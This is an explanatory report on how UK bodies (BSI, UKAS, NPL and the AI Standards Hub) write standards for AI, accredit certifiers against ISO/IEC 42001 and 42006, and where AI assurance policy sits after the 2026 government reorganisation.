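# UKAS, BSI, NPL and the AI Standards Hub: how the UK sets, measures and checks standards for AI

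## Who does what in the UK's quality infrastructure

The UK's national quality infrastructure is its system of standards, accreditation, measurement, conformity assessment and market surveillance. It exists so that people can rely on goods and services they cannot check themselves. The British Standards Institution (BSI) publishes standards, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) develops measurement, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks the organisations that test and certify. All three have recently begun to extend this work to artificial intelligence.

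Buyers of AI products may encounter the UK's quality infrastructure through a certificate. For example, a vendor of software that sorts job applications may tell an employer that an outside auditor has certified how the vendor manages AI. The employer cannot see inside the software and did not choose the auditor, whom the vendor paid. Whether the employer should believe the certificate depends on who wrote the requirements, who checked the vendor against them, and who checked the auditor.

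### The basic terms

A standard is a published document, agreed by consensus and usually voluntary, that sets out requirements or good practice. It can be a specification, a code of practice, a guide or a test method, according to the government's guide *The UK's National Quality Infrastructure*. The government also recognises some standards as a way for firms to show they meet legal requirements.

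Conformity assessment uses testing, inspection or certification to check that a product, service, process or organisation meets stated requirements. In certification, a certification body audits an organisation against a standard and issues a certificate if it complies. Metrology is the science of measurement, and it covers how uncertain a result is and what reference it can be traced to.

Accreditation is a formal finding that a certification body, laboratory or inspector is competent and impartial for a stated scope. In the UK, UKAS makes this finding. People often confuse accreditation with certification because both involve an assessment and an official document. A software company gets its certificate from a certification body, which in turn holds an accreditation. The Department for Business and Trade notes in *Accreditation and conformity assessment* (2020, revised August 2025) that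 people often describe accreditation as "checking the checkers". A vendor that advertises itself as "ISO accredited" should normally say "certified" instead. Accreditation applies only to its stated scope, so a body accredited to audit information security has not thereby shown that it can audit the management of AI.

The last part of the system is market surveillance, in which public authorities monitor goods on sale and act against any that are unsafe or non-compliant. This does little to help the employer in the example, because the authorities enforce legal requirements and the standard behind the vendor's certificate is voluntary.

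### From committee to certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and controls an organisation uses to govern its development or use of AI. A joint committee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, agreed the text. The committee's members are national standards bodies, and BSI is the UK member. Without an agreed text, each vendor could commission a certificate against its own list of promises, and a buyer comparing two vendors would have to read and weigh both lists.

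BSI then publishes the standard in the UK, although British firms could also buy the same text directly from ISO. BSI is also the channel through which British companies, researchers and consumer groups comment on drafts and propose changes. A country without a national standards body would have to accept standards as other countries wrote them.

Next, suppose the recruitment software firm hires a certification body. The auditors read the firm's AI policy and risk assessments, ask who is responsible if the software turns down applicants unfairly, and sample records to see whether staff follow the written procedures. The firm has to deal with serious shortcomings before it receives a certificate, which names the organisation, the standard and the activities covered. Without this audit, the employer would have to rely on the firm's own claims.

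However, the firm pays its auditor and can switch to another, so a lenient certification body may win customers from a strict one. UKAS therefore assesses whether a certification body's auditors understand the subject and whether it keeps commercial interests out of its decisions. An unaccredited body may be honest, but the employer can't easily tell whether it audited the firm carefully or just sold it a certificate.

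The law requires checks on UKAS itself. According to the Department for Business and Trade, the government must monitor UKAS at regular intervals, and UKAS must undergo international peer evaluation by an organisation that the Secretary of State has approved.

UKAS lists the organisations it has accredited on its website, so the employer can look up the certification body and see whether its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. The employer can then read the vendor's certificate to check whether it covers the part of the business that makes the recruitment software.

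All of this concerns how the firm manages AI. An auditor can confirm that the firm tests its software for bias and acts on the results without establishing how biased the software is, which somebody has to measure. Suppose the firm gives its software 200 applications from men and 200 equally qualified applications from women, and the software shortlists 30% of the men and 27% of the women. The 95% confidence interval for the three-point gap runs from about −6 to +12 points, so the firm cannot tell from this test whether the software favours men, women or neither. With 20,000 applications from each group and the same shortlisting rates, the interval shrinks to roughly 2 to 4 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

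A second laboratory using different applications might still get another figure, and without an agreed reference nobody could say which result was better. Metrology supplies that reference for weighing machines but mostly does not yet do so for recruitment software. An employer can therefore hold a sound certificate of good management for a product whose performance nobody has reliably established.

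### Legal standing and money

UKAS has the strongest legal basis of the bodies in this chain. The government appointed it as the sole national accreditation body under the Accreditation Regulations 2009. The wider rules come from a 2008 EU regulation. Great Britain kept an amended version after Brexit, while the EU's version still applies in Northern Ireland. The trade publication TheBigRedGuide reported that the new arrangements took effect on 1 January 2021 and confirmed UKAS in its role. The government also recommended at the time that businesses and public authorities buy conformity assessment services from UKAS-accredited bodies wherever available.

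The Department for Business and Trade justifies the monopoly on the grounds that accreditation is a public authority activity and public authorities do not compete to deliver services. The monopoly also has a practical justification. UKAS is an independent, not-for-profit organisation that funds itself largely by charging the bodies it assesses, so it has the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by its client. Because a certification body that finds UKAS too strict cannot switch to a rival British accreditor, UKAS has much less reason to be lenient. The department provides a small part of UKAS's funding, chiefly so that it can represent the UK in international accreditation, and sets its annual priorities under a memorandum of understanding.

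The monopoly covers only accreditation. A company may offer certificates without being accredited, and the department has acknowledged certification bodies' concern that more and more organisations do so. Such a company may commit an offence under the regulations on misleading marketing if it suggests that it holds official accreditation. A business also needs the Secretary of State's approval to put the word "accredited" in its name, and only accredited bodies may use the national symbols, which include the Royal Crown. For bodies operating in the UK, the government recognises only UKAS accreditation, except under mutual recognition agreements with other countries and in some sectors where it still accepts the EU's CE mark.

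Under a memorandum of understanding, the government recognises BSI as the national standards body, responsible for publishing international and European standards in the UK. BSI is a company with a royal charter and no shareholders, and it earns its income commercially, partly by selling standards and certification.

NPL, founded in 1900, is the UK's national metrology institute. It maintains the country's primary measurement standards, which are the references at the top of the chain of comparisons for units such as the kilogram and the second. Its operating company publishes accounts as other companies do, but a minister presented the latest annual report, NPL (2026), to Parliament.

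NPL depends on public contracts far more than UKAS does. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) paid for NPL's core programmes through the National Measurement System, which DSIT described as the country's infrastructure of measurement laboratories. DSIT later announced in a procurement notice that it would keep its existing contract structure for several more years from 1 April 2026. Stotles, a commercial database of public tenders, lists the award to NPL at about £363 million. According to Stotles's copy of the notice, DSIT had asked in 2025 whether any other supplier wanted to run all of one of nine measurement programmes, and none came forward.

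The Office for Product Safety and Standards, the national product regulator and part of the business department, leads on overall policy for the quality infrastructure, including accreditation and standards, but each department decides how to apply accreditation in its own field. The health department, for example, agreed with the business department in November 2023 that anyone planning a new quality assurance scheme in the NHS or social care must work with UKAS from an early stage. As worded, this rule would also cover a scheme for certifying AI tools in hospitals.

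The Alan Turing Institute is a research institute for data science and AI. In 2022 it launched the AI Standards Hub, a programme on AI standards, with BSI and NPL but not UKAS. The Institute is the only Hub partner with no official function in the quality infrastructure, and the government's guide does not list it among the institutions that deliver that infrastructure.

### The reorganisation of July 2026

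Until the summer of 2026, the Department for Business and Trade sponsored BSI and UKAS, and DSIT sponsored NPL. A sponsoring department oversees a body for the government and usually provides any public money it receives. On 21 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, changed both departments. The Cabinet Office announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that the business department would become the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) and that other departments would take over DSIT's functions. AI strategy, public-sector use of AI and the AI Security Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, went to the Cabinet Office. Other parts of DSIT went to BIST and to the enlarged culture department, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

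Little changed for BSI and UKAS except their sponsor's name. BIST, on its official page *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade* (2026), now issues the guidance on product conformity marks, so the old department's work in this area appears to have continued without a break.

BIST is very probably NPL's sponsor now, although the Cabinet Office did not mention the laboratory when it announced the changes. The National Audit Office, in *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade 2025-26* (2026), records that DSIT's responsibilities for science and innovation moved to BIST. DSIT's large research funders also moved to BIST. Nandy and Reynolds (2026), the secretaries of state for culture and for business, told a Commons committee that BIST had taken over sponsorship of UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. McDonald (2026), the science minister,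 described BIST as the sponsor of the research agency ARIA. DCMS (2026) left NPL off a list of its public bodies in September. If BIST does sponsor NPL, one department now oversees BSI, UKAS and NPL, which was not the case while DSIT existed.

Responsibility for AI assurance is harder to place. The term covers measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system or its governance can be trusted. Before the break-up, DSIT was clearly responsible for assurance policy, and it published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. The accompanying ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), presented assurance as a market Britain should build to raise confidence in AI and bring economic growth.

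The Cabinet Office did not mention AI assurance in July. In the same week, BCS, the professional body for computing, was launching the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, a government-backed effort to make AI auditing a recognised profession. Penketh reported in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that BCS was still waiting for official confirmation of where the consortium would sit.

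Ministers gave more detail in a letter to the Commons science committee, published on 9 September (UK Parliament, 2026, *Machinery of government changes*). They put BIST in charge of AI growth, investment and infrastructure, and admitted that a "small number of policy areas" had not yet been assigned to a department (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). The government expected to settle the rest by the end of September (MLex, 2026, *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry*). In November its website still showed the assurance roadmap under DSIT's name. This is weak evidence of continuing delay, because the roadmap is marked as a publication of the previous government and the current one may simply have left it there.

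Assurance policy could reasonably belong to either of two departments. If the government still sees assurance mainly as an industry to grow, the policy belongs with BIST, which sponsors BSI and UKAS. If it sees assurance as part of its approach to AI risk and regulation, the Cabinet Office is the natural place. Narayan (2026), the Minister for AI, wrote from the Cabinet Office in September in reply to a committee's questions about AI regulation. He serves in both departments, so he is probably responsible for the policy either way, but the published documents do not show which department's officials are.

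Even a short period of uncertainty is disruptive. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities would cause a loss of focus just as DSIT had recovered from its own earlier upheaval. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, saw merit in spreading technology policy across government but told reporters that it might also fragment delivery (Markson, 2026, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). That risk applies to AI assurance because a decision to require accredited certificates for AI would need both the department that sponsors UKAS and the one that sets AI strategy.

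## Standards: what the AI Standards Hub does and how UKAS relates to it

The July 2026 reorganisation hardly affected how AI standards are developed, because committees outside government write them. The joint committee behind ISO/IEC 42001, usually known as SC 42, dates from 2017. The AI Standards Hub helps people in the UK follow and take part in the committee's work, but has no vote on any standard.

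### How an AI standard is made

Each country has one vote on SC 42. BSI casts the UK's vote, and a BSI committee called ART/1 decides the UK's position. Organisations with an interest in AI, such as trade associations, professional bodies, universities and consumer groups, nominate the committee's members, and BSI does not pay them. The committee works by consensus, meaning that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, though some members may still disagree with the result.

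A new standard starts as a proposal. Two-thirds of the SC 42 members that vote have to support it, and at least five countries have to promise experts to work on it. National bodies nominate the experts, who form a working group and write the text. The experts contribute their own knowledge and do not speak for their countries. For example, James Gealy of SaferAI, an AI risk non-profit, is editing a specification for testing advanced language models, according to the speaker list of a conference run by the AI Standards Hub.

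The draft then goes to the national bodies for comment, and the working group has to deal with each comment. Once the text has settled, ISO and IEC circulate it as a draft international standard, and countries have twelve weeks to vote. BSI puts the draft on its website at this stage, and anyone can comment free of charge. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. So if thirty countries vote, eight can block a draft that the other twenty-two support. A draft that passes but needs technical changes goes to a final yes-or-no vote before publication. The whole process usually takes about three years.

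One vote in thirty will seldom decide the outcome, so British influence depends mostly on comments and on the experts in the working groups. If the recruitment software firm from the earlier example wants the next edition of ISO/IEC 42001 to require more testing for bias, it can comment on the public draft, and ART/1 will decide whether to put the point forward as the UK's. An employee in the working group could propose the wording a year or two earlier, when the text is easier to change. But the firm would have to pay for that employee's time over several years, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up.

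SC 42 is only one of several bodies that write AI standards. According to *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), a UK government strategy for digital standards, British officials helped shape a standard on the cyber security of AI at ETSI, a European standards body with more than 900 members. That standard draws on a code of practice the UK had already written.

### The Hub's origins and work

A firm that wants to take part in writing AI standards must first find out which body is working on which standard. The government proposed the Hub in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 partly to solve this problem, and NPL (2022) announced the pilot on 12 January 2022. Ministers chose the Alan Turing Institute to lead it, with support from BSI and NPL, according to the UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*.

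Over the following months, the three partners held six roundtables and surveyed more than 300 people to find out what they needed. The roundtable groups included AI start-ups, large companies that buy AI, regulators and consumer organisations. The AI Standards Hub reported that every group rated the importance of standards higher than the amount of thought it had given them, and that most people had very little experience of standards work. The Hub opened on 12 October 2022, according to the Bayes Centre's *AI Standards Hub recently launched by Turing*.

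The Hub divides its work into four areas. The first is an "observatory", whose main part is a searchable database of AI standards, published and in preparation. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023) recorded that the database held nearly 300 entries at the launch and 346 by the end of March 2023. Users can follow a standard and see what stage it has reached. Separate libraries cover government policy and research.

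The second area is community work, through events and online forums where people compare problems and agree on priorities. In its first six months the Hub held 13 events, which 801 people attended live. The third is online and in-person training in how standards bodies work and how to use what they publish. The fourth is research, such as surveys of existing standards and analyses of what is missing.

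The Turing Institute provides the AI Standards Hub with AI researchers and with contacts across universities and industry. During the pilot, it also coordinated the partners' dealings with the government. BSI contributes its experience of standards committees and the drafting process. NPL contributes its expertise in measurement, which matters when a standard requires a firm to show that a system is accurate or reliable. The Hub's website does not assign any of the four areas to a single partner.

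The Hub does not write or issue standards. Users who want to change a draft they find in its database have to follow a link to BSI's website and comment there. Users followed such links 793 times during the pilot. The Hub also does not certify companies or accredit certification bodies. BSI's certification business is separate, and BSI's role in the Hub does not make a BSI certificate more credible. An employer should therefore disregard any vendor that claims the Hub has approved its software.

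### The 2023 evaluation

DSIT gave the Hub about £1.3 million in seed funding and treated the six months from October 2022 to March 2023 as the pilot. It then commissioned Oxford Information Labs, a consultancy, to evaluate the results. DSIT itself surveyed the Hub's users, receiving 29 responses, and interviewed 16 people. The consultants sent a questionnaire to DSIT and the three partners and read the progress reports the partners had written during the pilot.

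Taylor and colleagues judged the pilot "widely successful". They reported that nearly 70% of survey respondents agreed that the Hub was helping the UK AI community to influence and engage with standards. That was 17 of the 25 people who answered the question; five were neutral and three disagreed.

The threshold for agreement was low. The evaluators counted a score of 6 or more as positive. The scale apparently ran from 1 to 10, as it did for a similar question, so random answers would have counted as positive half the time.

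The sample is also too small to support a precise percentage. Even if the 25 had been a random sample of the Hub's users, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 83%. But they had chosen to reply, and Taylor and colleagues warned that users who had lost interest were less likely to answer. All 29 respondents made up 3.3% of the 869 account holders. The finding that 82.4% considered the Hub a good place to collaborate needs the same caution, because with at most 29 respondents, that percentage can only mean 14 people out of 17.

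The survey is reasonable evidence that some people found the Hub useful. It cannot show that the Hub led more British organisations to comment on drafts or join committees, because it collected opinions about the UK AI community and there was no earlier survey for comparison. Most interviewees said they could not judge the Hub's effect on the use of standards. BSI could test the claim more directly by counting British comments and new committee members before and after October 2022. In its 2026 strategy, the UK government promised to monitor UK participation in standards bodies and to report on the strategy every year, which could eventually supply some of this evidence.

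In the interviews, people described standards as "impenetrable" and "excessively political". One interviewee from civil society complained that standards bodies gave newcomers a pile of "very boring documents" and no introduction. The interviewee thought training like the Hub's let people do more than turn up and vote. Others asked for industry-specific guidance and practical help in applying published standards. The evaluators' first recommendation was to plan for the Hub's long-term funding.

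The findings on how well the partners worked together are weaker, since they rest mostly on what the partners wrote about themselves.

### The Hub in 2025 and 2026

The Hub has continued well beyond its pilot, and its most visible activity is now an annual international conference. It held the second in Glasgow and online on 16 and 17 March 2026, with partners that included the OECD and the UN human rights office. NPL scientists and officials from Singapore, Canada and the United States compared national approaches to testing AI. The chair of the European committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act discussed a move from standards on risk towards standards on quality and performance, which would need meaningful measures for many uses of AI.

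NPL staff also took part in a session that gathered evidence on how companies carry out AI assurance and where existing standards fall short, which is close to the Hub's research work. But the conference mainly shows that the Hub can bring the right people together. Any effect of their discussions on the text of standards would only appear later, in the committees.

The Hub's current funding is unclear. Its website still credits DSIT, which the government broke up in July 2026. A month earlier, the government named the Hub in *Shaping Tomorrow* as a way to help British organisations overcome barriers to joining standards bodies, but gave no funding figure. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's database of public contracts, lists a £49,860 contract connected with the Hub, awarded to the consultancy Europe Economics for work from August 2025 to February 2026. The published summary describes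 the Hub's aims but not the work the consultants had to do.

The Turing Institute is still a partner but probably no longer leads the Hub alone. The contract notice of August 2025 describes the Hub as "led by" all three partners, whereas official documents from 2022 and 2023 named the Institute alone as leader. Florian Ostmann, who directed the Institute's work on the Hub, has since moved to the London School of Economics, according to LSE's *AI policy experts join DSI*. Three of the listed speakers at the Glasgow conference came from the Institute, seven from NPL and five from BSI. This fits a more equal partnership, though speaker numbers are a poor guide to who runs an organisation.

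### UKAS and the Hub's partners

UKAS became involved in the Hub after its launch, and by March 2026 the Hub was describing it as a partner. A UKAS staff member joined the partners' welcome at the Glasgow conference, and the programme for the closing panel listed UKAS with NPL, BSI and the Turing Institute as the Hub's "partner organisations". The Hub's website still calls the Hub a partnership of the three founders, but further down the same page it lists UKAS among "the organisations behind" the Hub.

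The Hub did not explain in either place when UKAS joined or on what terms. In its notice of the conference, *AI Standards Hub Global Summit 2026*, UKAS said only that it was pleased to highlight the event and would send staff. It is therefore safest to treat UKAS as a recent partner whose duties, if any, are unknown.

UKAS had already worked on AI with some of the same organisations. On 27 March 2024 it held an AI summit at London's Mansion House with the TIC Council, the global trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies. The theme was how to govern AI ethically without stifling innovation, according to *Shaping the Future of AI*, by UKAS's chief executive (Gantley, 2024). BINDT's *Accredited testing, inspection and certification sector is key to providing confidence* (2024) lists BSI and NPL on the panel with ISO, a German AI testing company and DSIT's head of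 AI assurance. It does not name the Turing Institute as a panellist.

The summit concluded that standards, testing and accreditation would have a major role in the ethical development of AI. This was to be expected from organisers whose members and customers sell audits and tests. The event did, however, lead to a lasting organisation. The participants supported a voluntary and non-binding agreement, the Walbrook Accord, which had three aims:

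- to promote the use of standards and accredited checks for AI
- to develop standards and methods for AI assurance
- to train the people who carry it out

UKAS and the TIC Council planned to sign the Walbrook Accord in Brussels on 14 May 2024, according to ILAC's *Walbrook Accord Slides for INETQI* (2024). The accord's supporters wanted to rely on existing ISO standards before writing new ones, as UKAS explained in *The role of accreditation in ethical AI governance and innovation*.

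UKAS and the TIC Council then founded the AI Quality Infrastructure (AIQI) Consortium to put the accord into practice. The consortium reports participants from more than 25 countries. It accepts standards bodies, accreditation bodies, certification companies, laboratories and measurement institutes, among others. The consortium's *Articles* profiles several members, including NPL, the computing body BCS, the Chartered Quality Institute and the new world association of accreditation bodies. It does not profile BSI or the Turing Institute, so it is unclear whether they are members.

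The consortium's chair, Adam Leon Smith, is also deputy chair of BSI's UK national AI standards committee. He can report practical problems that auditors raise to the people who decide the UK's position on draft standards, although this does not make the consortium part of the drafting process.

So far the consortium has mostly taught and advised. More than 3,500 people have taken its free course on ISO/IEC 42001, according to UKAS's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), and it has run webinars on certification and on the EU's AI Act. It is also working on a description of the skills that AI assessors need. The course figure measures interest in the standard and doesn't show that any of those people can audit an AI company competently.

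UKAS, BSI and NPL are also founding members of the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, a government-backed group that BCS leads. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* does not list the Turing Institute among the founding members. In its first year the group is due to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the information assurers need from the companies they examine. The list matters because an outside assessor can do little if a developer refuses to share its test results.

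BSI is also a customer of UKAS. UKAS announced that BSI was the first certification body it accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, so UKAS has to assess the certification work of an organisation it works alongside in both the Hub and the BCS group.

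## Accreditation: how UKAS checks those who certify AI management

Before UKAS would accredit BSI to certify AI management, BSI had to show that its auditors understood AI and that its commercial interests would not sway their decisions. UKAS took these requirements from two international standards for certification bodies.

### Three standards behind one certificate

The recruitment software firm has to meet ISO/IEC 42001, and its certification body has to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, a 2015 standard for anyone who certifies management systems, whether for energy use, information security or AI. That standard requires the body to manage threats to its impartiality, employ competent people, follow a set audit process and deal with appeals.

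ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not specify what an auditor of AI should know. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* therefore lists a third standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for certifying AI management. It came out in July 2025 and was written by SC 42, which had also written ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO/IEC (2025) set minimum qualifications for each auditor, including an education equivalent to university level, at least four years of work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. An auditor also needs 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing other management systems. An audit team must collectively know every control in the annex to ISO/IEC 42001 and understand data quality and bias. If the client's AI has seriously harmed someone, the team must be able to trace the incident to the part of the management system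 responsible.

One year of AI experience is a low requirement. A data protection officer who had spent a year on AI projects could meet it, although someone on the team must also understand the client's technology. A team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three information security audits can count instead. Without this exception few people could have led the first audits, but it also means that some early certificates may come from teams whose leader was new to auditing AI.

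### What UKAS examines

UKAS checks certification bodies partly by reviewing documents. It publishes a schedule for each body that lists what the accreditation covers and the body's internal procedures for its AI work. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI lists a manual for the certification scheme and a process for deciding whether to issue certificates. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for TUV UK also lists procedures for reviewing contracts and carrying out assessments.

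UKAS assessors also observe audits, because documents can show that an auditor has worked with AI for a year but not how well that auditor questions a client. Suppose the recruitment firm gives an auditor a report that its software passed a bias test. A good auditor would ask whose applications the firm used in the test and what it would have done if the software had failed. A poor auditor might file the report without asking either question, and the paperwork from the two audits could look much the same.

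In September 2025 UKAS was watching audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. It can watch only a sample of audits, and auditors may take more care than usual when they know an assessor is present.

UKAS itself also had to learn the subject. It drew up competence criteria for its assessors, hired specialists on contract and formed a technical advisory committee to define good practice in certifying AI management.

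The published schedules give buyers less detail about AI than about older subjects. For ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, UKAS lists the industries a certification body may cover. BSI's entry for electricity supply, for example, excludes nuclear generation. For AI, UKAS lists only four roles a client may have: developer, producer, provider and user. An employer cannot tell from this whether BSI's auditors know anything about recruitment. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to know the client's sector, but each certification body decides how much knowledge is enough.

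Buyers should check the certificate as well as the schedule, because an accredited body may also issue certificates outside its accreditation. UKAS's *Certification Body accreditation* lists a policy on this practice.

### The pilot and the bodies accredited so far

ISO/IEC 42001 came out on 18 December 2023, and UKAS soon asked certification bodies to say by 31 March 2024 whether they wanted accreditation for it. UKAS also asked how many clients they expected, how they described the scope of a certificate, and how many non-accredited certificates they had already issued. The last question suggests that UKAS expected some of them to have started certifying clients without accreditation.

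Eight bodies applied for the first phase of the pilot, according to UKAS's *Pilot accreditation update*, which BMTA, a British trade association for measurement and testing, reported on 23 July 2024. UKAS planned to begin assessments that autumn, but warned that unfinished standards such as ISO/IEC 42006 could affect the timing. ISO/IEC 42006 was not finished for another year, which probably lengthened the pilot. In the meantime, UKAS invited more applicants through its *Second call for expression of interest*, with a deadline of 30 June 2025.

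By September 2025, seven bodies were close to finishing: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TUV UK. Twelve more had applications in progress. UKAS did not explain why it named seven when eight had applied.

BSI was the first to be accredited and announced it on 17 November 2025. TÜV NORD, the German group that includes TUV UK, followed, and reported that its chief executive received the accreditation at a ceremony on 30 January 2026. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March. LRQA has also announced its accreditation, which appears in its UKAS *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), dated 13 November. NQA's schedule, which UKAS (2026) issued on 30 October, also covers ISO/IEC 42001.

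At least five bodies therefore held the accreditation by November 2026, all of them from the group of seven. Intertek apparently did not, since the summary of its scope in UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026), dated 30 October, does not list AI management. Schellman or some of the twelve later applicants may also have been accredited by then. UKAS has closed the pilot, and its ordinary operations team now handles new applications.

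Few companies seem to have bought certificates so far. BSI recently announced its fiftieth ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although 26% of the business leaders it surveyed in 2025 said their organisations were taking steps to align with the standard. Aligning with a standard costs less than an audit, and some of those organisations may never seek a certificate.

### Whether BSI was the world's first

BSI was the first certification body that UKAS accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, as UKAS confirmed in its announcement. BSI (2025) meant this when it called itself "the first certification body in the world accredited by" UKAS in November 2025. Read literally, the phrase is wrong, because UKAS accredits many certification bodies for other standards.

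Two months later, in January, BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* called the event "the world's first accreditation" for certifying AI management. The report otherwise follows UKAS's announcement closely, including the quotations, so it describes the same accreditation.

The world's-first claim is false. ANAB, an American accreditation body, opened its programme for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2024, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*. It had accredited Schellman by 24 September 2024, almost fourteen months before BSI's announcement (Schellman, 2024). BSI itself had announced in December 2024 that the Dutch accreditation body, RvA, had accredited it for the same standard (BSI, 2024). Intertek obtained accreditation from the joint body for Australia and New Zealand in July 2025 (Intertek, 2025).

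ANAB and RvA, the American and Dutch counterparts of UKAS, made their 2024 decisions before ISO/IEC 42006 was finished. UKAS accredited BSI later, when it could use the finished standard. BSI has since added ANAB's accreditation to those from UKAS and RvA (BSI, 2026).

### What a certificate shows about a model

Because the auditors assess how a firm manages AI, an accredited certificate does not show that a particular model is safe or accurate. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to carry a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The recruitment firm could follow all its procedures and still sell software that ranks applicants badly, for instance if it set a low accuracy target and met it.

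Another limitation is that a firm may retrain its model several times between audits. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between full ones. At the next audit, the auditors can check whether the firm repeated its tests after each change. Until then, the certificate stays valid even if no outsider has examined the new version.

The auditors might never see the model. Before the audit, the certification body asks the client what material, such as source code or raw data, the client will withhold as confidential. It then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. A certification body that insists on access may lose a paying client, so UKAS has good reason to look closely at these decisions.

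UKAS has sometimes been careless about this distinction. When it announced BSI's accreditation, it described ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework "ensuring that systems are safe", which a management standard cannot do. Firms with good procedures plausibly catch more faults, but neither UKAS nor BSI supported its announcement with a comparison of certified and uncertified firms.

An employer who wants to know about the software itself needs someone to test it. BSI sells a service called Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing, in which it examines a client's algorithms, models and datasets, but UKAS's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover this service. ISO/IEC 42001 is the only AI item in the summary of BSI's management systems schedule dated 17 April 2026. A buyer offered any newer BSI scheme for AI should therefore ask for a current schedule that names it rather than assume the existing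 accreditation covers it.

BSI's accreditation to assess AI systems themselves comes from the Netherlands. BSI (2026) announced in March that RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, had given it temporary accreditation to assess biometric systems, such as facial recognition, under the EU's AI Act. General rules for schemes that assess AI systems are still being prepared. ISO/IEC (2026) put a draft framework, ISO/IEC 42007, out for comment, and the German consultation on it ran until 3 November 2026.

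### BSI as publisher and certifier

BSI publishes ISO/IEC 42001 in the UK and sells both copies of it and certification against it. It also publishes ISO/IEC 42006, which UKAS uses to judge BSI's own auditors. These roles raise concerns that BSI could shape the requirements to suit its certification business or be lenient with clients who buy other things from it.

BSI has limited power over the text. It casts one national vote on the international committee, and members from outside BSI decide how to cast it. One of them is Esther Mallowah, who works for the accountancy body ICAEW, according to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*. BSI's competitors certify against the same text, so a requirement that made certifying easier would also help them.

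To prevent favouritism towards clients, ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certification bodies from offering consultancy on management systems, because they would later be auditing their own advice. They must also identify and manage risks to their impartiality, including those from their ownership and finances. The people who carried out an audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds bans specific to AI certification. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name, or outsource its certification work. Its staff may teach public courses if they give only generic information.

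BSI's structure gives some further protection because UKAS accredited a separate company within the BSI group, BSI Assurance UK Ltd. If that company's auditors became too lenient, UKAS could suspend its accreditation without interfering with the publication of British standards.

These safeguards do more to keep individual audits impartial than to keep BSI's public advice about standards impartial. Publishing a standard does not count as consultancy, so the rules allow one group to publish a standard and certify companies against it. BSI earns more if more companies decide they need ISO/IEC 42001, even if it audits every one of them fairly. When BSI announced its UKAS accreditation, it warned of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors. The warning may be justified, but it also promoted BSI's own accredited service. Companies that dislike BSI's double role can now use LRQA or NQA,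 neither of which is the national standards body.

Separating auditing from advising is difficult for other certifiers too. LRQA, for example, advertises "gap analysis", a review of what a company still lacks, alongside its ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Under ISO/IEC 42006, work before the audit may only settle its scope and establish whether the client is ready. If the reviewer told the recruitment firm how to redesign its bias testing, LRQA could not properly certify the result. LRQA may well keep its reviews within these rules. A customer cannot tell from an advertisement, but UKAS can ask to see the reports.

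### Whether a profession should come first

UKAS had not yet accredited anyone for AI management when the government published its assurance roadmap on 3 September 2025. DSIT considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance. The government could support a profession whose members are certified or registered. It could encourage certification of particular methods, such as a way of auditing for bias. Or it could rely on accreditation of the firms that do the work. DSIT decided to begin with the profession.

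It argued that the market was not mature enough for the other two to deliver their full benefits. Assurance firms' services vary so much that one set of requirements would hardly fit them all, and there were few standards to check them against. Good practice was also still changing, so a certificate for a method might suggest a consensus that did not exist. DSIT was also concerned about cost and pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the expense put many firms off.

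The argument is convincing for tests of AI products, where methods are still unsettled, but weaker for the certification of AI management. ISO/IEC 42006 had been available since July, and UKAS accredited BSI less than three months after the roadmap appeared. DSIT itself wrote that accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible way to improve assurance firms in the near term, which is hard to reconcile with its preference for a profession.

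A profession also needs some things DSIT found missing, above all agreement on what a competent assurer should know. DSIT accepted that it was too early to set up a regulated professional body. Its stronger point was that firms struggled to recruit staff with the right mix of skills, and that accreditation does not provide training.

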